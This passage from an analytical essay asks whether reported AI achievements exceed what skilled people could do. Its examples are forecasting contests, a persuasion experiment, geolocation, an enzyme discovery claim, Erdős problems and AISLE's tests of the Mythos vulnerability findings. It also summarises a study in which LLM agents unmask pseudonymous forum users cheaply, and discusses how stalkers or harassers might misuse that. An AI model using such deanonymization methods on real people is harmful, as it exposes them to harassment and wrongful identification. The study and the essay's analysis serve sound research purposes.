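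*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that the Pro team's lead had shrunk to 0.26 points (p = 0.935) and that only four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Good Judgment's reply had cited the Pros' record of beating AI models "by a large margin", which was true until 2025 but no longer is.

On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In autumn 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots had come 23rd in the Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

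The Cup is weaker evidence than the team tournaments. Its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, according to the Hindustan Times. The scoring also rewards being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can check every question daily over a person with a job. With only about fifty questions a season, placings vary a lot. Preseen-Chestnut finished in the top ten in spring and was 40th partway through the summer. A forecaster who works with Preseen, the company behind that bot, acknowledges in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future) that Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests.

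Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because no contest shows AI systems clearly ahead of the best people. But the results would be close if both sides had reached the limit of what anyone can predict, and also if the bots were in the process of overtaking people. Two close seasons in a row aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The ties also cover only ordinary short-term questions. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* listed types of question on which AI forecasters are largely unproven. These include questions about events decades away and conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, and the experts Scott Alexander consulted thought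 superforecasters were still ahead.

### Debate champions and canvassers

AI systems clearly outperform people at persuasion in at least one kind of contest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy proposals for the UK on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model without being told which, then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

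The researchers made an unusual effort to find strong opponents. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online survey workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI models. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the ten proposals and paid them for about eight hours of preparation each. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

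| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best survey workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Even the best individuals had smaller effects than the AI models. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each survey worker and debater, and the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI models in the same experiments.

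Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims, but they weren't significantly more persuasive, and the AI models still led by 4.1 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI models to human reply length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Before the coaching, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the more claims persuaders made, the more they changed people's minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate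 ones.

So a well-prepared debater is roughly as persuasive as an AI model that has to write at the debater's pace. This supports the dedicated-analyst argument against the claim that the models have a uniquely irresistible way of arguing. But it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess, because speed seems to account for the models' whole lead in typed conversation.

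The researchers didn't test a human team. Six debaters writing at their usual pace could produce 294 words in about 90 seconds, although they would have to agree on who would argue what, and the other person would still have to wait. A file of prepared paragraphs might help more. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-written text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. They acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the human persuaders. A team with simple tools, the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, could well do better than any of the individuals did.

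In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from the same firm competed with an AI model to raise money for Save the Children, for which the firm had previously collected £824,297. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect on participants' views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

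None of the experiments tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it, because their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest. People give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey. Giving away part of a pound does cost them something, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. Hackenburg and colleagues also call their donation low-stakes. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to try to talk people into something that seriously harms them, which an ethics committee would have good reason to forbid.

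The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. AI models shifted opinions 50% further than elite debaters did, which could not have happened if trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve. This result applies to typed conversations between strangers, though, and a trusted friend or a salesman in the room might be more persuasive than either the models or the debaters.

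### Where was this photograph taken?

Narayanan and Kapoor named their tasks in advance. More often, an AI system does something that looks impossible, and someone only later points to a person who can do it too. This happened in 2025 with GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a picture from Google Street View and guess where it was taken.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, could name the exact Californian beach in a photograph. Scott Alexander then tested the model on five pictures in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, using a long prompt Piper had written. One picture came from Street View, and four were old personal photographs that had never been online. He removed metadata that might reveal a location and flipped the images to make them harder to match.

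| Picture | Where it was | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Border of Texas and New Mexico | The right region, with an exact guess about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, although it got the period right |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
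| A brown rectangle of river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong as its fourth choice |

When Alexander added that the river photograph dated from 2008, o3 ranked the Mekong first but chose a spot more than a thousand miles away. It also guessed that his old house in Michigan was in Minnesota. Still, o3's guesses about the plain and the rocks unsettled him so much that he compared himself to a chimpanzee seeing a helicopter.

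Alexander then read that Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr master, had lost only narrowly to o3, and that some people who tried the same pictures had beaten the model's score. That would put o3 near the top of the human range. Alexander wasn't convinced, because Patterson had not used Piper's prompt, which she said improved the results a lot, and about half of his pictures contained visible place names. If the pictures are so easy that every good player comes close, luck decides who wins. Alexander doubted that anyone could have located the beach or the rocks.

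A reader, Alex Zavoluk, answered Alexander with the example of Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr champion who quickly makes such guesses on YouTube while talking about something else. In some clips Rainbolt locates pictures of nothing but blue sky. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* that this should worry people more. He argued that almost nobody would have predicted that a human could do this, so we are evidently poor judges of what is possible and should expect still bigger surprises from a superintelligence.

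That is a good answer to someone who feels reassured by Rainbolt, but it doesn't settle whether o3 did anything a person couldn't. Much of Rainbolt's skill depends on recognizing roadside posts and utility poles and knowing which Google car photographed which region, none of which would help with a private snapshot of rocks. Nobody had given him Alexander's pictures. The clips of him are also selected, and in one he attributes his guess mostly to luck.

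The evidence in o3's favour was selected too, since Piper's beach photograph became famous because o3 got it right. When a reader called Disordered Fermion tried ten photographs, o3 did best at tourist spots. It identified a resort in Costa Rica exactly but mistook central Illinois for Japan. Another reader pointed out that a flag among high rocks beside a trodden path suggests Everest to almost anyone. Alexander tested this with two other mountains. o3 recognised the slopes of Mount Fuji but missed Mount Olympus, even when he gave it the full photograph.

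In a more systematic comparison, the 2025 benchmark GeoBench placed the best models about level with human professionals, with a Google model ahead of o3. A second benchmark, DeepGuessr, ranked models only against each other. Another reader, Daniel Kang, recalled that a system built by Stanford students had already beaten a professional player in 2022.

During the argument, the human comparison changed from a typical viewer, who has no idea where the pictured beach is, to Rainbolt, one of the best GeoGuessr players in the world. Comparing o3 with him is a fair test of the claim that no human can do what o3 did, but a poor test of whether o3 gives ordinary people an ability they lacked, because very few of them know anyone like him.

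### What a fair contest needs

People and AI systems in a contest should answer the same questions in the same weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects a single round would soon be out of date again. It would prefer a permanent competition in which both sides keep updating their forecasts, decision-makers suggest the questions, and the results are public.

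Equal tools are harder to arrange, because the best human forecasters already use AI for research. If a team of them ties with a bot team, that doesn't show that people would have managed without AI. Organisers should therefore decide beforehand what they want to test. They should exclude language models from the human side if the contest is meant to support the dedicated-analyst argument, but allow them if it is about whether people still add anything to AI.

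The organisers should also compare a pool of AI forecasters with a pool of human forecasters, and choose the members of each by their results on other questions, as Metaculus does with its bots. They could add a human team whose members discuss the questions. Taking the median of ten separate forecasts evens out individual errors, but members who talk can also share a fact that only one of them has noticed.

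Finally, the test needs enough questions. Metaculus's spring tournament had 99, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300. At three seasons a year and 99 shared questions a season, collecting that many would take more than four years, and the bots would change many times before the last question resolved. To reach that margin sooner, Metaculus would have to ask the Pros far more questions each season.

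## Checking whether people had already done it, and how much help the comparison had

Once a discovery is public, nobody can fairly test whether people could have made it themselves, because any competent participant will have read the answer. The evidence has to come from what people did before it became public.

| Situation | What it shows about people |
|---|---|
| People had already done it | They can do it |
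| People had tried and failed | It is probably hard for them, depending on how many tried and how seriously |
| No one had tried | Very little |
| People can follow the result once shown it | They can understand it, but perhaps could not have found it |

People may be able to follow a result in any of the other three situations. Finding a result is usually harder than checking it, so being able to follow one doesn't prove that people could have found it, though it often feels like proof. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. The answer is 89,681 and 96,079, which anyone can confirm with a pencil in a few minutes. Finding it by trying each prime number in turn takes more than 8,000 divisions. Jevons underestimated people, but we know this because the mathematician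 Derrick Norman Lehmer found the two numbers about thirty years later, not because the answer is easy to check.

### An enzyme system and a group in Copenhagen

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

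According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents running on Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and the other for an unknown protein. Nobody yet knew what the system did, and other scientists had not reviewed the results.

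The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system, not that the enzyme itself was new.

Days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen challenged even that. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had shared its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Anthropic maintains that the discovery was Claude's own.

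The two sides disagree mainly about where Claude's result came from, which is a separate question from what people can do. If the Copenhagen group had recognised the whole system before September, people had already done it, even if Claude never saw their work. If the group knew only about the enzyme, its four years of work don't prove anything about the part Anthropic claims. Dated notebooks or drafts could show which features the group had recognised and when.

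Checking whether Claude had help requires different records. What a scientist types to one copy of a model does not automatically pass to other copies. It would have had to enter the training data or reach the agents through a search or stored notes, and Anthropic is best placed to check whether it did. If it did, the announcement is weak evidence of what Claude can discover unaided. If not, Claude independently found something that specialists had spent years on.

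Comparing the four years with the 21 hours would be misleading, because the group may have spent most of its time trying to learn what the system does, which Anthropic has not found out either. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to do the agents' sifting. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they worked for 19,950 hours in total, or more than eleven working years for one person. By the company's figures, an expert could have done the search in far fewer hours than the agents used.

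Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system. With so many people working on related problems, readers could safely take "no one had found this" to mean only that no one had published it.

### Answers in old papers

Sometimes people have already published the answer and others have forgotten it. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records which are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this badly misrepresented what had happened, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

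People had already done the mathematics for those ten problems, so a claim that the model had gone beyond their work was false. The model was still useful because it found papers that a specialist who maintains the list had missed. Searches like this also make it easier to check the next claim of a first solution.

The case of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is less clear-cut. In this system, language models write and revise programs while an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind presented its result as the first improvement on Strassen's method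 in this setting in 56 years.

Readers soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs 48 multiplications for this size, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Both methods require *a* times *b* to equal *b* times *a*, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices. AlphaEvolve's method does not require this, so a programmer can treat a huge matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices and use the same method again to multiply those. The work then grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.793, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method, where *n* is the number of rows.

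People had already multiplied two 4×4 grids of numbers in 48 steps before Strassen, but Winograd's and Waksman's methods could not be reused on blocks. DeepMind marked this distinction with the words "in this setting", which people repeating the claim could easily leave out. A few weeks later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that avoids the complex numbers AlphaEvolve had used. They clearly understood the result well enough to improve it, but by then they knew that 48 steps were possible.

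### Eight models and one function

The most heavily cited rebuttal of Anthropic's Mythos announcement came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. AISLE tested whether cheaper models could spot the flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April 2026. Knowing that there is something to find is already a form of help, and AISLE gave the models much more than that. Its comparison was with other AI models rather than people, but it used the same reasoning as the dedicated-analyst argument, that a feat matters less if something less remarkable could have done it.

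In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, reports giving eight small models the single function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. He explained what the function was for and where its input came from, and asked for a security assessment. All eight detected the flaw, including a model with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost 11 cents per million tokens. For a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD, the models also received a hint about what to consider, and only one of the eight recovered the full explanation.

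Fort described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve when searching a whole program, and said he had not shown that they could find the flaw and exploit it on their own.

Some of the people who cited him were less careful. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie used the result as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos was, since AISLE "was able to replicate many of Anthropic’s published anecdotes" with cheaper public models. They do not mention the isolated code, although they ask how often Mythos raises false alarms. Marcus kept a short qualifier in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, writing that open models can do a fair amount of what Mythos does "in a simplified preparation".

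In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that all eight models had discovered the same issue as Mythos, but he left out the preparation. He also listed a second test by the head of the AI company Hugging Face. As a reader pointed out under the article, the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting AISLE, so Newport had counted one experiment twice.

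The main reply to AISLE is that isolating the code removes the hard part. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and telling a needle from a single straw. Anthropic gave Mythos much less help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that amounted to asking the model to find a vulnerability in a program. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs. Each copy then started from a different file and could run the program to check suspected bugs.

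A model that catches every known flaw can still be useless for searching a whole program, because it may also flag sound code. After a reader asked about false alarms, Fort gave six models a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. It will produce 6,670 reports, and only one in 667 will be right. False alarms would probably be rarer in a real program, because a freshly repaired function looks more like a flawed one than most code does.

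The security company Semgrep tested the effect of isolation directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models first the whole file containing each flaw and then just the function, with eight attempts at each. Fort responded to the criticism with a scanner, described in *System Over Model*. The scanner uses a cheap model to write a briefing on each file, then a second request to look for flaws, and several rounds of review that are meant to remove mistakes.

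| Test on the FreeBSD flaw | What the models received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, eight small models | The function and an explanation of its role | 8 of 8 |
| Semgrep, three leading models | The function | 24 of 24, none with a complete account |
| Semgrep, the same three models | The whole file | 2 of 24 as the main finding |
| Fort's scanner, six models | The whole file, a briefing and rounds of review | 13 of 18 |

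Both sets of whole-file tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In Semgrep's tests, it made the flaw its main finding in two of eight attempts, while Fort's scanner, using the same model, reported the flaw in all three runs. Eleven runs are too few to rule out luck, but the gap suggests Fort is right that the system around a model matters. The gap also means that nobody can say whether "GPT-5.4 could have found it" without describing that system.

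With his scanner, Fort answers much of the criticism about the FreeBSD flaw, but not about the subtler OpenBSD flaw, which he does not claim to have found again this way. Other tests for the OpenBSD flaw gave conflicting results. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it all eight times in Semgrep's whole-file test, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by the company Vidoc in which the same model reproduced it all three times.

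Even in whole-file tests, testers who know the answer choose a file that contains a flaw, and they may unintentionally adjust their prompts until the tool finds it. New discoveries avoid this problem. Fort ran his scanner over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code, and hundreds of reports survived its automatic review. His team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real bugs, at least one of which FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed. Model use for all of this work, including the benchmark tests, cost less than $100. AISLE later credited itself and Anthropic with three newly catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that people don't need Mythos, but these findings are much better evidence for its view than the eight-out-of-eight result.

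Unequal help can also put Mythos at a disadvantage. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, it ranked 15th of 17 on one measure, the share of known flaws found. The test covered a single class of flaw, but Mythos was running inside a product set up to look for many.

### "I would have seen that"

A human expert who reads a finished bug report gets the same help as AISLE's eight models did. The expert learns which file and function to look at, what is wrong, and that there is definitely a bug to find. An expert who then says "I would have seen that" knows only that they can see the bug now. Mozilla's engineers were in this position when they judged that an elite researcher could have found any of the 271 Firefox bugs.

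Experts make this mistake in good faith. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Similarly, someone who has just read a clear explanation of a flaw can't easily recall how the code looked before they read the explanation.

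The cost of a discovery also looks lower afterwards. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other problems. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", since nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. Similarly, counting only the afternoon a human researcher spent on the right function leaves out the months spent on all the others.

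A sceptic could test an expert's claim by giving the expert a set of functions, some with undisclosed flaws and some without, and not saying how many of each there are. The sceptic would then count both the flaws the expert found and the false alarms. Giving the expert the whole program and a deadline would be fairer still.

Some experts make a different claim, which hindsight does not undermine. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, that "We’ve never had a problem finding vulnerabilities", and that his field has a pile of them it doesn't fix. This is good evidence that people find many vulnerabilities, but no evidence that they would have found a particular one that had gone unreported for 27 years. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly said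 that good specialists can break whichever program they pick but can't get through every program.

### What failed attempts are worth

If people had tried to do something for years and failed, an AI system's success looks more impressive. How much more depends on how likely those failures were. Suppose a team working for a year has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* team-years all fail is

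(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 10%, twenty team-years all fail with a probability of 0.9²⁰, which is about 12%. That is unlucky, but not remarkable.

| Chance of success per team-year | Chance that twenty team-years all fail |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0% | 100% |

Twenty team-years without a solution are strong evidence against a 20% chance of success per team-year, but they barely distinguish a 1% chance from none. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that people cannot solve the problem at all and that each team-year has a 10% chance of solving it. After twenty failures, they should put the second possibility at about 11%. If the second possibility were a 1% chance per team-year instead, its probability should fall only from 50% to 45%.

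A record like this doesn't necessarily refute the dedicated-analyst argument. If a team has a 5% chance of succeeding in a year, twenty failures in twenty team-years are quite likely, yet fifty teams working for one year would have a 92% chance of at least one success. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody had put in that much effort. But the sceptic then has to defend the 5% with other evidence, because the failures don't support it.

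The formula also assumes that every team-year was a serious attempt. If only five of the twenty were, and the rest had no real chance of success, the probability that all twenty fail rises from 12% to 59%. If no one tried, failure was certain and is not evidence that the problem was hard. Many of Erdős's problems may have had almost no attempts, since some appear only once, in an old paper that few people have read.

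The number of team-years spent on a problem is a guess, because some attempts go unrecorded. Mathematicians seldom publish months of failed work, so many people may have tried and failed to solve a problem that looks neglected. Unrecorded successes, such as unpublished laboratory work, can make a result look new when someone has already achieved it.

Software has the same problem. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that is among the most thoroughly tested in the world. Carlini and colleagues stress that every fuzzer and every human reviewer had missed it. These misses may not amount to a long record of failure, because the flaw appears only under conditions that ordinary video never comes near. Millions of random test files may each have had almost no chance of exposing it, and nobody knows how many reviewers read those particular lines with that kind of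 flaw in mind.

### Problem 1196

Erdős problem 1196 has one of the better records of serious human effort. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* of a primitive set never exceeds a fixed limit, which is the same for every such set. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked whether the sum can be more than slightly above 1 when all the members are very large.

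The mathematician Jared Lichtman had proved a closely related Erdős conjecture after four years of work. He also spent years on problem 1196, consulted experts including the Fields medallist James Maynard, and brought the limit for large members down to about 1.4. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof of the full result without human guidance.

The proof uses the von Mangoldt function, which students meet early in the study of prime numbers. It equals log *p* for any power of a prime *p*, and zero for every other number. Its values over all the divisors of a number *n* add up to log *n*. For example, the divisors of 12 with nonzero values are 2, 4 and 3, which give log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Dividing each term by log *n* therefore gives probabilities that add up to 1.

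Lichtman, Terence Tao and several colleagues later developed the idea using random walks. Each step goes from a number to one of its divisors or multiples, chosen according to these probabilities. A walk that moves only to divisors, or only to multiples, can pass through at most one member of a primitive set, because no member divides another. This limits how much the members can contribute to the total.

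Mathematicians were impressed. Lichtman said that everyone since 1935 had started by passing from analysis to probability, and that the model had not. He compared this to finding a chess opening that people had overlooked out of taste and convention, although he called the idea clever rather than original. Tao thought the proof revealed a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit, and that this was worth more than solving the one problem. On Reddit, Joshua Zelinsky stressed that people had worked on the problem, and that the proof mostly took a different direction from the existing literature.

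These reactions show that the model had not dug up an old solution and that people had already worked on the problem. They don't show that people couldn't have solved it. If all the earlier attempts began with the same unhelpful move, they were not independent, and twenty failures may be little stronger evidence of difficulty than one. A team that deliberately avoided the usual opening might have had a much better chance. But people had 90 years to try that, and it is far easier to suggest now that the model's solution has shown which move to leave out.

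Once they had the proof, Lichtman, Tao and their colleagues used its method, with further help from AI models, to settle other conjectures and to give a short new proof of the one that had taken Lichtman four years. This shows how well they understood the idea, but not how long they would have taken to reach it without the model.

Anyone judging such a success also needs to know how many problems the model failed to solve. If it tried 500 and solved one, people's failure to solve that one is less striking, because a model that tries so many is likely to hit on one that people happened to miss. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a FrontierMath set of Erdős problems. A fixed list lets researchers count a model's failures as well as its successes. It would help just as much if mathematicians recorded which of the problems they had tried, by what method and for how long.

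## Weighing cost, speed and scale

Someone can be right that people could have matched an AI system but wrong about what that implies. People mostly act when a result is worth more to them than it costs, so something that was always possible but seldom worth doing can become common when its cost falls far enough.

How common it becomes depends on the cases nobody used to bother with. Suppose there are 100,000 pieces of information, each worth at least $1 to somebody, and that half are worth at least $2, a hundredth are worth at least $100, and so on in the same proportion.

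| Cost of obtaining one piece | Number worth obtaining | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 667 | $100,000 |
| $4 | 25,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 | 100,000 | $100,000 |

In this invented example, buyers spend the same amount at every price, but they learn 150 times as much at the lowest one. With other values, the fall in cost could matter far less. If every piece were worth more than $150, people would have been buying them all along, and the lower price would only save them money. If every piece were worth less than $1, nobody would buy any at either price. The effect therefore depends on how many cases are worth more than the new cost but less than the old one, as Reid Hoffman's 2,000 personalised books were.

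### Finding the people behind pseudonyms

Many people write online under pseudonyms but reveal their city, profession or an unusual hobby. A patient investigator can sometimes combine such details to identify the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the same.

The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they would know the right answers and would not expose anyone who was hiding their identity. They used a language model to strip names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each user, then gave the description to an agent that could search the web.

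The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), gave 25 wrong names and abstained 86 times, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90% (confidence interval 86% to 93%). Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

The second test used material from people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It apparently named nine correctly, named the wrong person for two and gave no name for the other 22, so its precision was 82%. The researchers had no list of correct answers and judged the matches by hand, so they are unsure of the true rate.

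Lermen and colleagues write that the agent uses "the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognize", and that the change is in the cost. They do not claim that it has an ability people lack. They accept the main premise of the dedicated-analyst argument but conclude that people can no longer rely on a pseudonym, whereas a sceptic would conclude that little has changed.

They also warn that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page has little reason to be careful about mentioning an employer. In a smaller test, the agent identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn pages for career advice.

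The researchers expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real accounts better than the success rate, because a cautious system can abstain when the evidence is thin. But the agent gave a wrong name for about 7% of the Hacker News users. If that rate held for harder accounts and the agent correctly identified only 10% of them, more than four in ten of the names it gave would still be wrong.

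There is less evidence for the human side of the comparison. The paper's abstract says the agent matches "what would take hours for a dedicated human investigator", but the experiments compare AI with older software, not with people. The hours are a plausible estimate, but nobody timed an investigator on these profiles or checked whether a person would have identified more or fewer than 67% of them.

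### The price of 100,000 names

Suppose an investigator spends three hours on each account and costs $50 an hour. Searching for the owners of 100,000 accounts would take 300,000 person-hours, or about 170 people working for a year, and would cost $15 million. At $1 to $4 per profile, the agent would cost $100,000 to $400,000. The three-hour figure is a guess, and the investigators' total hours and cost rise or fall in proportion to it.

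| Investigator's time per account | Cost of 100,000 accounts | Compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $2.5 million | 6 to 25 times as much |
| 3 hours | $15 million | 38 to 150 times as much |
| 10 hours | $50 million | 125 to 500 times as much |

The agent is cheaper in every row, but the table leaves out the cost of checking its answers. At the Hacker News rates, it would produce about 67,000 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones. Having a person spend 15 minutes checking each name would add about $930,000, more than the search itself costs. The whole job would then cost $1.0 million to $1.3 million, and the agent's cost advantage over investigators working three hours per account would shrink to a factor of 11 to 15. Somebody sending advertisements or threats might skip the checking, and the mistakes would then harm the people wrongly named.

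For some searchers, needing less time and money changes little. A stalker obsessed with one person may always have been willing to spend three hours, or thirty. A government that wants to find a few dissidents can already pay investigators. The largest change is for searchers who want many names but have little interest in any single one, such as a company building customer profiles or a group planning to harass everyone who posted on a forum.

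The agent would also be faster. If it took ten minutes per account, 100 copies running at once would get through all 100,000 in a week. In principle, a large enough team of people could keep up, because each account is a separate job. But somebody would have to recruit about 9,000 investigators for that week, and needing so many people is itself a protection, because any of them might refuse the work or tell a journalist about it.

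Lower costs can also help the people under threat. Mozilla has argued that cheap discovery of software bugs favours defenders. A software company can search its own code and repair a bug before anyone attacks. But a person who revealed too much on a forum ten years ago can delete only the original posts, not the copies others have made. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to their users' posts and that AI companies watch for this kind of misuse. They doubt that the companies could reliably stop it, because summarising a profile or searching the web looks harmless on its own.

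### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when nothing forbids finding or combining it, but doing so takes too much effort. American judges argued about it long before language models existed, and one side often made a version of the dedicated-analyst argument.

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether journalists could obtain a man's "rap sheet" from the FBI. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms, which the FBI compiles from reports by local, state and federal agencies. Over 24 million people had one, according to the Court's opinion. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked only for the entries on Charles Medico that were already public record. His family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman.

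An appeals court had sided largely with the journalists because the original information was public. By that reasoning, the compiled rap sheet told them only what they could have found in the original records. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. They held that Medico had a privacy interest in the rap sheet even though its parts were public, and called this an interest in its "practical obscurity".

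The ruling interpreted an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which people can request government records, and left anyone free to visit the courthouses. It relied partly on the law's purpose of letting the public see how agencies behave, and a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little about the FBI. So the case doesn't establish a general right to remain hard to find, but it rejects the idea that a compilation is harmless whenever someone could have assembled it by hand.

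### The cost of following a car

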